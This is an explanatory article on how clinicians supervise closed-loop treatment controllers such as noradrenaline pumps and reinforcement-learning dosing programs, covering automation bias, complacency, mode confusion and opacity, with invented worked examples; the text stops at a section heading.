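# Automation bias and opacity when clinicians rely on adaptive AI treatment controllers

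## What is an adaptive treatment controller, and what is left for the clinician to do?

A treatment controller is a medical device that measures a patient and changes the treatment it delivers without a clinician ordering each change. The most familiar kind is the insulin pump that responds to a glucose sensor. Others adjust the oxygen a ventilator supplies, the depth of anaesthesia, or the current an implanted electrode delivers to the brain. These devices work in a closed loop, in which each measurement sets the treatment and the treatment changes the next measurement. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) compares this to cruise control, where the driver chooses a speed and the car adjusts engine power to hold it. Decision support, by contrast, only recommends a treatment, and a clinician decides whether to order it.

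Someone still has to supervise a treatment controller, which is difficult for two reasons. People tend to believe an automated system without checking it (automation bias), and they often cannot find out what the system is doing, why, or what it will do next (opacity).

Blood pressure control illustrates why hospitals want such devices. In most intensive care units, a person reads the monitor and resets the drug pump by hand, which Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026) describe as the current clinical standard in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*. Manual control does not work especially well. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, cite observational data in which patients on noradrenaline spent about half their treatment time outside the intended pressure range.

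### The loop, part by part

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), lists three parts of these devices: a sensor that measures something in the patient, a control algorithm that computes a change in treatment, and an actuator that delivers it. The patient completes the loop, and anything else that shifts the measurement is a disturbance.

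In an invented example, a 70 kg woman is in intensive care with septic shock, in which infection widens the blood vessels and blood pressure falls. She is receiving noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage), which narrows the vessels. Her doctor has set a target for mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 65 mmHg, the usual starting target in septic shock. The sensor is a catheter in her wrist artery, and the actuator is a syringe pump. Her blood vessels are also part of the loop, because the next reading depends on how strongly they respond to the drug. A dose of sedative, a turn in bed or a worsening infection would each be a disturbance.

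Most controllers for this class of drug use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula, which Sriram and colleagues explain term by term. It starts from the error, here the target minus the measured pressure. The proportional term grows with the present error. The integral term grows with the error accumulated so far, so that a patient who responds weakly ends up on a higher dose. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and slows the correction as the pressure nears the target. Each term has a weight, called a gain, and a designer can set any gain to zero. The invented controller has no derivative term and recalculates every five minutes:

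rate = 0.10 + 0.004 × error + 0.002 × sum of errors

The rate is in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and 0.10 is the rate that was holding her at 65 when the doctor switched the controller on. The gain of 0.004 comes from a controller tested on anaesthetised dogs in *Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure* (Sasaki, Kawada and colleagues, 2024). The other numbers are made up. At noon a sedative takes effect and her pressure drops. The sedative wears off around 13:30.

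| Time | Pressure (mmHg) | Error | Sum of errors | Infusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:55 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 12:00 | 57 | 8 | 8 | 0.10 + 0.032 + 0.016 = 0.148 |
| 12:05 | 62 | 3 | 11 | 0.10 + 0.012 + 0.022 = 0.134 |
| 13:30 | 65 | 0 | 20 | 0.10 + 0 + 0.040 = 0.140 |
| 13:35 | 70 | −5 | 15 | 0.10 − 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.110 |

At 12:05 the pump slows down while the pressure is still below target, because the proportional term has shrunk faster than the integral term has grown. This is normal, but it would look like a fault to a nurse passing the bed. At 13:30 the monitor shows the same pressure as before noon, 65, but the patient now needs 40% more drug to stay there. Someone who watched only the pressure would conclude that nothing had changed.

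Delay limits what any such formula can do. Felippe and colleagues put the lag between a change in noradrenaline and its effect at three to five minutes. A controller that corrects much faster than the patient responds can keep adding drug when the last dose was already enough, so the pressure overshoots. Update intervals vary widely between designs. The dog controller updated every two seconds. Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, used a seven-minute interval in a patient trial, then estimated from their recordings that the lag was nearer fifteen minutes and recommended the longer interval for later studies.

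Working controllers also have limits outside the formula. Merouani and colleagues' controller could change the infusion by at most 20% at a time without human oversight, so it would have set the rate to 0.12 after the noon reading, not 0.148. At higher infusion rates, two such changes in a row set off an alarm, and a member of the medical team had to assess the patient and accept or refuse the change. Sasaki and colleagues stopped the infusion whenever pressure rose more than 10 mmHg above target. The invented controller has the same stop rule and a ceiling of 0.30. If the arterial signal fails, it enters fallback mode, the state in which a controller that has detected a fault stops operating automatically. An alarm then sounds, and the pump holds the last rate until a person changes it.

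### Four meanings of "adaptive"

Everything in the table above is feedback. A fixed formula sets the dose from the readings, so the same sequence of readings would produce the same doses in any patient at any hospital. Many people would already call this adaptive.

A self-tuning controller also adjusts its own settings to the patient under treatment, and starts the tuning over with the next patient. Suppose it calculates over the first hours that this woman responds weakly to noradrenaline, and raises the proportional gain from 0.004 to 0.006. The same fall to 57 mmHg would then give a rate of 0.164 instead of 0.148. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) uses this sense of adaptivity, defining it as taking account of the patient's response to earlier doses.

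In a learned controller, software derives the rule for choosing treatment from data, typically the records of many past patients. The manufacturer may then freeze the rule. A frozen controller can be very hard to understand, but it will respond to a given input next year as it does today. A continually learning controller keeps updating its rule from new data while in use, so a reading of 57 might lead to one dose in March and another in June for every patient on the ward, even though nobody at the bedside changed a setting.

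Authors use "adaptive" for different techniques. Merouani and colleagues called their method adaptive and counted it as artificial intelligence, yet it was fuzzy logic, which applies tabulated rules by degrees instead of all-or-nothing. AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*, use the word for reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the highest long-run score. Readers who see "adaptive AI" in a trial's title therefore know very little about the device until they read the methods section.

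### Which devices act, and which have learned

Most systems in this field can be classified by whether they change the treatment themselves or only advise, and by whether people wrote their rules or software learned them from data.

| System | Acts or advises | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Acts | Engineered formula, self-tuning in some products |
| Closed-loop ventilation | Acts | Engineered rules and formulas |
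| Closed-loop anaesthesia | Acts | Mostly engineered formulas |
| Noradrenaline infusion | Acts | PID formulas or fuzzy rules |
| Adaptive deep brain stimulation | Acts | Thresholds that a clinician programs |
| Implanted defibrillator | Acts | Preset rules |
| Reinforcement-learning dosing for sepsis | Advises | Learned from patient records |

Treatment controllers are furthest along in insulin delivery, where people with diabetes wear them at home. Some commercial ventilators also adjust their own settings, but only those that regulate something in the patient are treatment controllers. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes loops of this kind from loops that regulate something in the machine, such as the oxygen fraction the clinician has set.

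Seger and Cannesson reported in 2020 that no fully automated anaesthesia delivery system had approval for commercial use in the United States, while some other markets already had machines that adjusted anaesthetic gas. Their statement about the United States is now out of date, because the FDA approved GE's gas-control software in 2022. Adaptive deep brain stimulation reads electrical activity from the implanted electrode and raises or lowers the current in response. It reached the American market in February 2025, when the FDA approved Medtronic's system for Parkinson's disease.

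Noradrenaline controllers are still mostly a research technology. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, found six randomised trials with 215 patients in total, all testing engineered controllers.

Almost all the learned systems only give advice. Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning programs on the records of septic patients to recommend doses of fluid and noradrenaline, but the programs do not control the pump. For heart rhythm, AbuBaha and colleagues observe that most deployed AI issues alerts or risk scores and leaves the treatment to someone else, while defibrillators deliver shocks according to preset rules. Their examples of reinforcement learning for controlling the heart and circulation are computer studies. They regard trial and error on live patients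 as unacceptable, so developers have to judge a learned rule from recorded data.

Devices that deliver treatment automatically using a learned rule are currently rare in routine care. Most evidence on how clinicians work with learned systems therefore comes from systems that advise, while studies of automatic treatment have mostly involved devices with engineered rules. Anyone predicting how a nurse would supervise a learned noradrenaline controller has to draw on both bodies of evidence, although neither fits that case.

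### Levels of automation

Some designs fall between systems that act and systems that advise. Avital and colleagues describe one, the provider-in-loop system, which has every part of a closed loop but by design needs a clinician's approval before it delivers anything. They add that decision-support, provider-in-loop and closed-loop systems may all use virtually the same algorithm. Connecting a decision-support program to a pump and removing the approval button would make it a treatment controller without changing its dosing rule, but would completely change the supervisor's work.

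The review also uses a separate scale, from Parvinian and colleagues, based on who makes which decision. Level one is manual control. At level two, a clinician sets the target and the device pursues it. At level three, the device also sets the target, and at level four it also chooses the type of therapy and when to start and stop. Every fluid controller in the review was either at level two or decision support. The noradrenaline example is at level two.

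A device's level does not depend on how complex its software is. A level-three device could run on a few simple rules, even if a level-two device contains a large neural network. One device can also move between levels during one night, as the controller in the septic shock trial did each time it needed a clinician's consent to make a change.

### What remains for the supervisor

Before starting the controller, a clinician has to decide whether it is right for the patient. Noradrenaline treats low blood pressure caused by widened vessels. If the woman's pressure is falling because she is bleeding, she needs blood, but the controller will narrow her vessels and hold her pressure at 65 mmHg for a while. Its formula cannot distinguish bleeding from widened vessels. *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* describes this as a general property of present controllers,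 each of which handles a single condition or intervention without accounting for the patient's overall state.

At level two, the clinician also sets the target. Merouani and colleagues let it vary between 65 and 75 mmHg with the patient's underlying condition, and one of the later trials used a target of 80 to 90 mmHg after high-risk abdominal surgery. Setting the target too high carries risks. Sriram and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no survival benefit above 70 mmHg in patients on such drugs, and an association with more heart rhythm disturbances. A controller that holds its target precisely will score well on every measure of control even if the target is wrong.

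The clinician still monitors the patient, but watches for a different sign. When a nurse adjusts the pump by hand, falling blood pressure is the warning. A closed-loop controller may hold the pressure steady while the patient gets worse, so the warning is a change in the infusion rate. The FDA guidance describes this case, in which automatic changes in therapy keep a measurement steady and the alarm that would have alerted someone never sounds.

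The supervising clinician can override the controller at any time. In the septic shock trial, the intensivist could interrupt the computer and set the dose manually. Returning to automatic control takes some care, because the controller may have no record of what the patient received during manual control. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for this information.

Fallback is the hardest of these jobs. Suppose the arterial catheter blocks. The nurse who responds to the alarm has no continuous pressure reading and only a few minutes to work out whether the infusion rate set by the controller is still right. She needs to know how the rate has changed over the past few hours and how to titrate by hand. Felippe and colleagues want hospitals to decide in advance who monitors the loop, what triggers a manual takeover and how staff train for failures.

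The supervisor in this story is a nurse because the device takes over a task that intensive care nurses often do. They titrated manually in the comparison group in three of the six trials that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues collected. The doctor who chose the target may be asleep or in another unit. During an operation, the supervisor is usually an anaesthetist in the same room. With automated insulin delivery, it is the patient or a parent, who has had some training but has other things to do, and who can often change the target too. Nobody watches an implanted stimulator or defibrillator from moment to moment. A clinician programs its limits and reviews the recordings at the next appointment, so supervision is mostly retrospective.

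The FDA guidance defines four things that can go wrong with a person in this position. One is automation bias, the tendency to put more trust in information from automation without verifying it. For example, the nurse sees 65 on the screen and accepts it, although the trace from the artery has gone flat. This is more serious with a treatment controller because the drug is already flowing by the time anybody could check.

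Complacency means that clinicians monitor the device less regularly or less vigilantly because they suspect error less and believe more strongly in its accuracy. Clinicians can also lose situational awareness, becoming less aware of the state of the patient or the technology, because the device now makes the clinical decisions and carries them out. For example, a nurse who has not touched the pump since noon may not know that the rate went from 0.10 to 0.14.

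Skill degradation is slower. When automation consistently carries out clinical choices, people lose some of their ability to make and carry out those choices themselves. The loss may stay hidden until a problem, such as a blocked catheter, requires them to act.

The four do not always occur together. A nurse who checks the screen every ten minutes is not complacent, but she may still believe a false reading. Even a fully sceptical nurse will lose track of the dose if the display doesn't show past doses. A study that counts glances at the monitor therefore measures complacency at best, and gives little evidence of what the nurse believed.

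## How does supervising a controller lead clinicians into error?

Most of the theory of over-reliance on automation comes from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and much of it goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which considered what happens to plant operators once a computer controls the process. The computers it discussed followed rules that engineers had written and acted without waiting for approval, so they have more in common with a noradrenaline controller than decision aids do.

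Her argument starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and automates every task that a computer can do. The operator gets whatever is left, which usually means watching the computer and taking over when it fails. But the computer was installed because it does the job better than the operator, who now has to check its work. It also weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

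The nurse in the noradrenaline example had this problem at 12:05, when the pump slowed although the pressure was still 3 mmHg below target. To confirm that this was correct, she would have had to do some arithmetic with the running sum of errors, then repeat the calculation five minutes later.

### Why attention moves elsewhere

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happened. A controller that rarely fails is such a source. If a nurse checks the screen every ten minutes during twelve-hour shifts, and the controller develops a fault once in 200 shifts, she will check it 14,400 times for every fault. People who control a process by hand are better placed to stay attentive, because they look at the reading to choose their next action.

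Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, although somebody has to notice when the alarm system has failed.

Later researchers kept much of this account but changed the explanation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, explains both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) supports this. Participants who had several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. When monitoring was their only task, reliability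 made no difference.

On this view, complacency can be a sensible use of time rather than laziness, as when a nurse turns from a controller that has been right all week to a patient in the next bed who needs help. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that such a strategy may be rational.

Trust reinforces the shift, because people check a system less once they have seen it work. They then notice fewer mistakes, which gives them even less reason to check. Making the automation less reliable does not solve the problem. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues cite, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but they still caught fewer than people doing the task by hand. Both experts and novices become complacent.

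Eye-tracking studies have found that operators who miss automation failures look less at the display of the automated process. However, complacency persisted when researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, so a nurse can fail to take in the infusion rate even when it is directly in front of her.

Intensive care clinicians have many competing tasks. The FDA considers it a benefit that treatment controllers spare caregivers simple readjustments, freeing them for other parts of the patient's care. This benefit is real, but it also creates the conditions for complacency.

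Researchers disagree about how to measure complacency. Some infer it when a person misses a failure, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because it makes the outcome part of the definition. Others compare how often people check with how often they should, which requires first working out the right frequency. In Merritt and colleagues' survey of 475 online workers, attitudes to monitoring correlated moderately (absolute value 0.42) with how often respondents said they would check automation in imagined scenarios, but no respondent was supervising a real system.

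### A randomised test with anaesthetists

Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, tested whether automation lowers vigilance among 20 anaesthetists at a hospital in Hong Kong. Ten, chosen at random, used software that copied vital signs from the monitor into the anaesthetic record, and the other ten kept the record by hand. The software did not treat the patient or advise on treatment, and it used no learned rules.

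Each anaesthetist took over a simulated leg amputation and looked after the patient for 45 minutes. Tourniquet pain, the release of the tourniquet and bleeding occurred in the middle of the scenario, with quiet periods before and after. To measure vigilance, the researchers had a colleague playing the scrub nurse make the sound of suction tubing, which can indicate blood loss, at six points. They also telephoned the anaesthetist with nine questions about the patient, such as the most likely cause of low blood pressure.

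| Measure | Automatic record | Manual record |
|---|---|---|
| Suction sounds noticed (mean) | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Questions answered correctly (median) | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Mental workload, 0 to 100 (mean) | 34.2 | 46.7 |
| Share of task time spent entering data | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Completeness of the record (median) | 100% | 75% |

Tse and colleagues predicted that automation would lower vigilance but found that it did not, and they concluded that automatic records reduce workload without compromising vigilance. Their data only weakly support the claim about vigilance. They acknowledged that the study was too small to detect a difference in situational awareness, but the vigilance result rests on the same 20 people. Individual scores varied so much that a 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 30 percentage points worse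 to 30 points better, which is nearly two of the six sounds in either direction.

The manual group also worked in a less familiar way, which may have lowered its scores. Every participant faced a crisis, whereas Tse and colleagues thought complacency might arise in uneventful operations.

Even a much larger study of record keeping would apply only partly to treatment controllers. An anaesthetist with an automatic record still chooses and gives the drugs, so she has to keep looking at the monitor. A treatment controller, by contrast, takes over the dosing decisions and changes the reading that the supervisor is watching. And if Bainbridge was right about logs, copying numbers onto a chart may never have done much for attention.

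### When there is no recommendation to reject

Researchers often divide the errors people make with automation into errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she orders the wrong dose because a program recommended it, and an error of omission if she misses a problem because the program did not mention it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make a similar distinction for decision aids in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associating incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency.

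A doctor using decision support has at least one chance to catch a mistake, when she orders the dose. Experiments on unsafe AI recommendations test whether doctors catch mistakes at this point. A treatment controller gives doses without a doctor ordering each one, so the supervisor's typical error is failing to intervene when the controller gives too much or too little of a drug.

The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* includes a hypothetical case about an autonomous insulin pump. The pump has managed septic patients successfully before, but does not detect that the present patient needs tighter control of blood sugar. In the example, a clinician notices the discrepancy because she has been trained on such failures and the pump displays an explanation. Without the training and the explanation, she might never think about the dose, because she does not have to order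 it.

Errors of commission can still occur wherever a controller needs a clinician's consent, as Merouani and colleagues' controller did for some changes. A clinician who accepted such a change without examining the patient would be making the same mistake as a doctor who signs a bad recommendation.

### How a controller can hide a bleed

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. She was writing about industrial plants, but a treatment controller can hide a patient's deterioration in the same way.

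Suppose that the woman with septic shock has been recovering for two days. Her noradrenaline rate is down to 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the doctor restarts the controller from there. The target is still 65 mmHg, the ceiling is still 0.30, and the formula has the same gains as before:

rate = 0.05 + 0.004 × error + 0.002 × sum of errors

Just after 14:00, an ulcer in her stomach starts to bleed slowly.

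| Time | Pressure (mmHg) | Sum of errors | Infusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 65 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 15:00 | 63 | 24 | 0.106 |
| 16:00 | 63 | 48 | 0.154 |
| 17:00 | 63 | 72 | 0.202 |
| 18:00 | 63 | 96 | 0.250 |
| 19:00 | 63 | 120 | 0.298 |
| 19:30 | 54 | still rising | 0.300 (ceiling) |

For five hours, the pressure stays 2 mmHg below target, which looks like ordinary variation. But the small errors add up, and by 19:00 the patient is receiving six times as much drug as at 14:00. Her vessels have narrowed around a shrinking volume of blood. This keeps the pressure up, but less blood may be reaching her organs. When the controller reaches its ceiling, it cannot compensate further, and the pressure falls.

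A nurse adjusting the pump by hand would have made each of those increases herself, and after several she would probably have asked why the patient needed so much. A controller with a stronger integral term would keep the pressure even closer to 65, giving clinicians less warning of the bleed.

Some trial evidence bears on this risk but does not settle it. *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management* reports a randomised trial of 38 surgical patients that Alexandre Joosten led at a French hospital. In half of the patients, an engineered controller adjusted noradrenaline automatically while separate decision-support software advised on fluids. In the other half, clinicians managed both by hand. The controller changed the infusion rate more than 1,000 times per operation, whereas clinicians made a median of 15 changes by hand. A supervisor could not consider so many tiny changes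 one at a time and would have to look for the trend.

Joosten and colleagues acknowledge that drugs of this type can mask a loss of blood volume. Yet patients in the automated group had better blood flow than the others, even though they lost about twice as much blood. They also had lower lactate after surgery, which suggests that their tissues were getting enough oxygen, and their total noradrenaline dose was over 40% lower.

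The fluid software may explain much of this, because it kept assessing whether the patient needed more fluid. The principal investigator also supervised the computers in every automated case, alongside the usual anaesthetist. A pressure controller working alone, with a busy nurse in charge of it, would have neither safeguard. Joosten and colleagues say that their pressure controller is not sufficient on its own.

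### Mode confusion and sudden handover

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a device is in one mode but it is in another. The noradrenaline controller can be in automatic, manual or fallback mode, and its screen might show an infusion rate in all three. Suppose the arterial catheter blocks at 18:00 in the bleeding example, and a passing colleague silences the alarm. The pump holds its last rate, 0.25. When the nurse returns, she sees that the rate has stopped changing and concludes that the patient is stable, but nothing is adjusting the dose any more.

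Conversely, if she wrongly thinks the pump is in manual mode and turns up the rate, the controller will overwrite her change at its next calculation.

Devices that change their own rules are harder to supervise. York's hypothetical insulin pump switches the patient to a different dosing scale when it calculates a 70% likelihood that the change is necessary, and it displays a marker indicating the uncertainty. A nurse who missed the marker would keep judging each dose by the old scale.

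A nurse who does recognise fallback mode still has to take over, often with very little time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, forming predictions and plans as well as learning the current readings. A nurse responding to a blocked catheter gets no such preparation. If she does not know that the rate was 0.05 four hours earlier, she has no reason to suspect a bleed and may treat 0.25 as this patient's normal dose.

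York's guidance describes a less abrupt handover, in which the insulin pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar and calls the nurse in advance. She can then review what the pump has done and what it predicts will happen. The pump can't give this advance warning when a catheter becomes blocked.

The nurse's skills may also have declined. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Operators lose their sense of how much to change and when without practice, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. A nurse who is out of practice may increase the noradrenaline again before the last increase has worked. If the blood pressure then swings, she will find it hard to tell whether the patient or her own dosing is the cause. She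 may need more skill than usual when she takes over, because something has often already gone wrong.

Knowledge also fades if people do not use it. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automation were relying on skills from manual work that their successors would never acquire. Tse and colleagues saw a mild version of this at a Hong Kong hospital that trained junior anaesthetists only on automatic records, so the researchers had to teach the manual group to chart by hand. A physician in *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* had a similar worry about people with diabetes whose automated insulin delivery fails.

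Bainbridge's reasoning implies that a more reliable controller gives its supervisors less practice at taking over, and she suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Her examples came from industry, and she gave no figure for how quickly these skills decline.

### Relying too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse". They use "disuse" for the opposite problem, when people neglect or reject automation that would have helped them.

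Supervising a controller can lead a clinician to override it needlessly. At 12:05 in the original example, the nurse could easily have decided that the pump was slowing by mistake and turned it up by hand. If the pressure had then overshot, she might well have blamed the controller for that too.

People may also switch a device off after a single error. Merritt and colleagues describe research on the "all-or-none" belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. People who held this belief lost more trust after an automation error. Suppose a nurse flushes the arterial line and produces a false high reading, and the controller stops the infusion because the pressure appears to be more than 10 mmHg above target. The controller's formula is sound, but a nurse with this belief may use manual control for the rest of the night. The same belief could have led her to trust the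 controller too much before the error.

Alarms lose their value if most of them are trivial, and Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing lights confuse operators. A nurse can therefore rely too much on a controller's dosing and too little on its alarms. This would be especially dangerous during a hidden bleed, when an alarm about the rising infusion rate may be the only thing that alerts her to the bleeding.

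Operators sometimes reject automation for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts when no managers were present. She connected this with the importance of skill to workers, both for their status and for their confidence that they could take over if necessary. Distrust can also worsen performance when the automation stays on. In a study she cites, a computer aid reduced overall performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

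Joosten's trial gives some idea of what patients might lose if a clinician switches off a working controller. Patients under manual control spent a median of 21.5% of the operation with blood pressure below 90% of their usual value, compared with 1.2% in the automated group. However, the trial was small and did not find a significant difference in complications.

Overriding the controller is sometimes the right decision. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability, and argues that many common safety measures depend on it. York's guidance calls for a manual override on the insulin pump, so that a nurse can act on a doctor's spoken order before the electronic one arrives. Researchers therefore cannot measure under-reliance by counting overrides unless they know whether the controller's dose was right for the patient. A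 nurse who noticed the rising infusion rate at 16:00, took over the pump and called a doctor to look for bleeding would be overriding a controller that had no technical fault.

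## What about the controller can the clinician not see?

Opacity depends on the user as well as the software. The formula in the noradrenaline example fits on one line, but a nurse at the bedside may never have seen it. An engineer with the device's log could explain every dose that puzzles the nurse. Clinicians can also make different mistakes depending on which fact they are missing.

| What the nurse cannot see | Example | Possible misreading |
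|---|---|---|
| The present mode and its limits | The infusion has reached its ceiling and stays at 0.30 | "The dose is steady, so the patient is stable" |
| The reason for the last change | A self-tuning controller has raised its gain, which raises the dose | "The infection is getting worse" |
| The objective | A learned controller scores higher when it gives less drug, and it lowers the dose | "The patient needs less support" |
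| The data behind the rule | A controller trained on intensive care records runs in an emergency department | "The rule was made for patients like this one" |
| The next action | The controller is about to raise the dose | "Nothing is correcting this pressure, so I should turn up another drug" |
| The effect of an update | New software raises the dose more slowly when pressure falls | "The rate is below the level that used to mean trouble" |

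A better display would fill some of these gaps. The FDA recommends that the device show its current mode, warn users when it is approaching its operating limits, and give the reason when it switches modes. A controller with a fixed formula could also show its next step. At 12:05 in the original example, the screen might have read "If pressure stays at 62, next rate 0.140", and the nurse would have known to expect another increase if the pressure did not recover.

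The objective and the training data are harder to display, because they shaped the rule long before anyone connected the device to this patient.

### Decision tables and physiological models

A decision table is the easiest kind of controller to follow. One row might specify a 10% increase in the infusion whenever the pressure is more than 5 mmHg below target, and a nurse can look up that row and check the calculation.

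But a readable rule may lack evidence for the way a device uses it. The FDA gives the example of a table that researchers tested with hourly adjustments and that a device then applies more often. If the pressure stayed low for three hours, three hourly increases of 10% would raise the dose by a third. A device that applied the same row every five minutes would make 36 increases and, without a dose limit, multiply the dose by about 31. The nurse could understand the row without knowing that nobody had tested it at five-minute intervals.

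Engineers can instead start from a physiological model, a set of equations for how patients respond to treatment. If, in the model, each extra 0.01 of noradrenaline raises blood pressure by 1 mmHg after four minutes, the controller corrects a fall of 8 mmHg with an extra 0.08. According to the FDA, this approach makes a controller easier to evaluate because it offers physiological insight and transparency.

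A model can also help at the bedside if the screen shows the pressure it predicts. When the prediction is 65 and the pressure only reaches 60, the nurse can see that this patient is not responding as the model assumes, even if she does not understand the equations. However, she would probably not spot a bad assumption within them, such as a normal blood volume in a patient who is bleeding.

### How a learned policy chooses a dose

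In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that links each condition of the patient to a treatment. A policy may include neither a table to look up nor an equation for the patient's response. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on records of 21,189 intensive care stays. It recommended doses of fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow blood vessels. They tested the policy only on past records.

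The policy is built from states, actions and a reward. A state summarises the patient's condition, based on measurements and recent treatments, which Liu and colleagues sorted into 200 states. An action is a choice of treatment, here one of 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for the next four hours. The reward is the score that the software is designed to maximise, which was +1 if the patient was discharged, −1 if the patient died, and nothing in between.

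The Q-value of an action is its expected long-run reward:

Q(state, action) = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

In each state, a standard policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, and that Q-value is the value of the state. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) set it at 0.99 for a similar advisory program, so that late deaths counted almost as much as early ones.

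Suppose that a program has to choose between noradrenaline rates of 0.05 and 0.15 for Patient A. To keep the sums short, γ is 1 and the only reward comes at discharge or death. In four hours the patient will be either better, a state worth 0.80, or worse, a state worth 0.30. The program estimates a 64% chance of improvement at the lower rate and 62% at the higher one:

Q(0.05) = 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.62

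Q(0.15) = 0.62 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 0.61

For Patient B, the estimated chance of improvement is also 64% at the lower rate, but only 20% at the higher one. With rewards of +1 and −1, the estimated chance of survival is the Q-value plus one, divided by two.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of 0.05 | 0.62 (81% survival) | 0.62 (81% survival) |
| Q-value of 0.15 | 0.61 (80.5% survival) | 0.40 (70% survival) |
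| What the screen shows | Recommended rate: 0.05 | Recommended rate: 0.05 |

The two recommendations look equally authoritative. For Patient B, the program estimates that the higher rate would lower survival by 11 percentage points. For Patient A, the difference is half a point, which could easily be an error in the estimates. A doctor who had her own reasons to prefer 0.15 for Patient A could choose it with almost no estimated loss of survival, but she couldn't see that on the screen.

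Near-ties like this one may be common. Tang and colleagues trained their program on data from 20,940 patients with sepsis and looked for actions whose value was within about 5% of the best. Half of the states had more than one such action. In some states, the program valued very high doses of fluid and vasopressor nearly the same as no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that neither choice changed the outcome, but few doctors would regard the two as interchangeable.

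Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating confidence bounds for each Q-value. Their display showed a range of acceptable doses, a range of rejected doses, and doses absent from the records. Most software discards this information. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same loss in programs that classify bone marrow cells, which can display a 52% to 48% split as a definite answer.

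If someone connected such a policy to a pump, clinicians would have no recommendation to question. A near-tie would also make the pump hard to predict. A trivial difference in one reading could change the choice for Patient A from 0.05 to 0.15, tripling the dose even though the patient had hardly changed. The nurse would have good reason to think something had gone badly wrong.

### What the reward and the records leave out

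A policy can be trained toward an objective that clinicians would not guess. In the sepsis task of *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward depends on a score for organ failure, with a penalty for heavy vasopressor use. Part of the organ failure score is calculated from the vasopressor dose, so cutting the dose improves the score immediately, before the patient's body has responded.

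Small changes to the reward can also change the advice. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for short-term falls in the predicted risk of death, the average recommended fluid dropped from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. A doctor could not have told from either recommendation which reward had produced it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that the weights in such a reward are value judgements. For example, a reward for short hospital stays can favour discharging people too early.

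The records can also bias the software against high doses. Suppose one state includes 100 mildly ill patients who received low doses and 100 severely ill patients who received high doses. Ten of the mildly ill patients died, as did 40 of the severely ill. Software that cannot separate the two groups will associate high doses with four times the mortality, even if the drug saved lives. Liu and colleagues found this kind of bias against aggressive treatment and reduced it by defining states so that patients in the same state had received more similar care. A doctor who did not know about the bias might take a low recommended dose as evidence that more of the drug would harm her patient.

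A policy may also need data that are unavailable in a new setting. The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an attempt to assess whether the AI Clinician, a sepsis program trained on intensive care records, would suit emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of the emergency patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

### Why an update leaves users with an old picture

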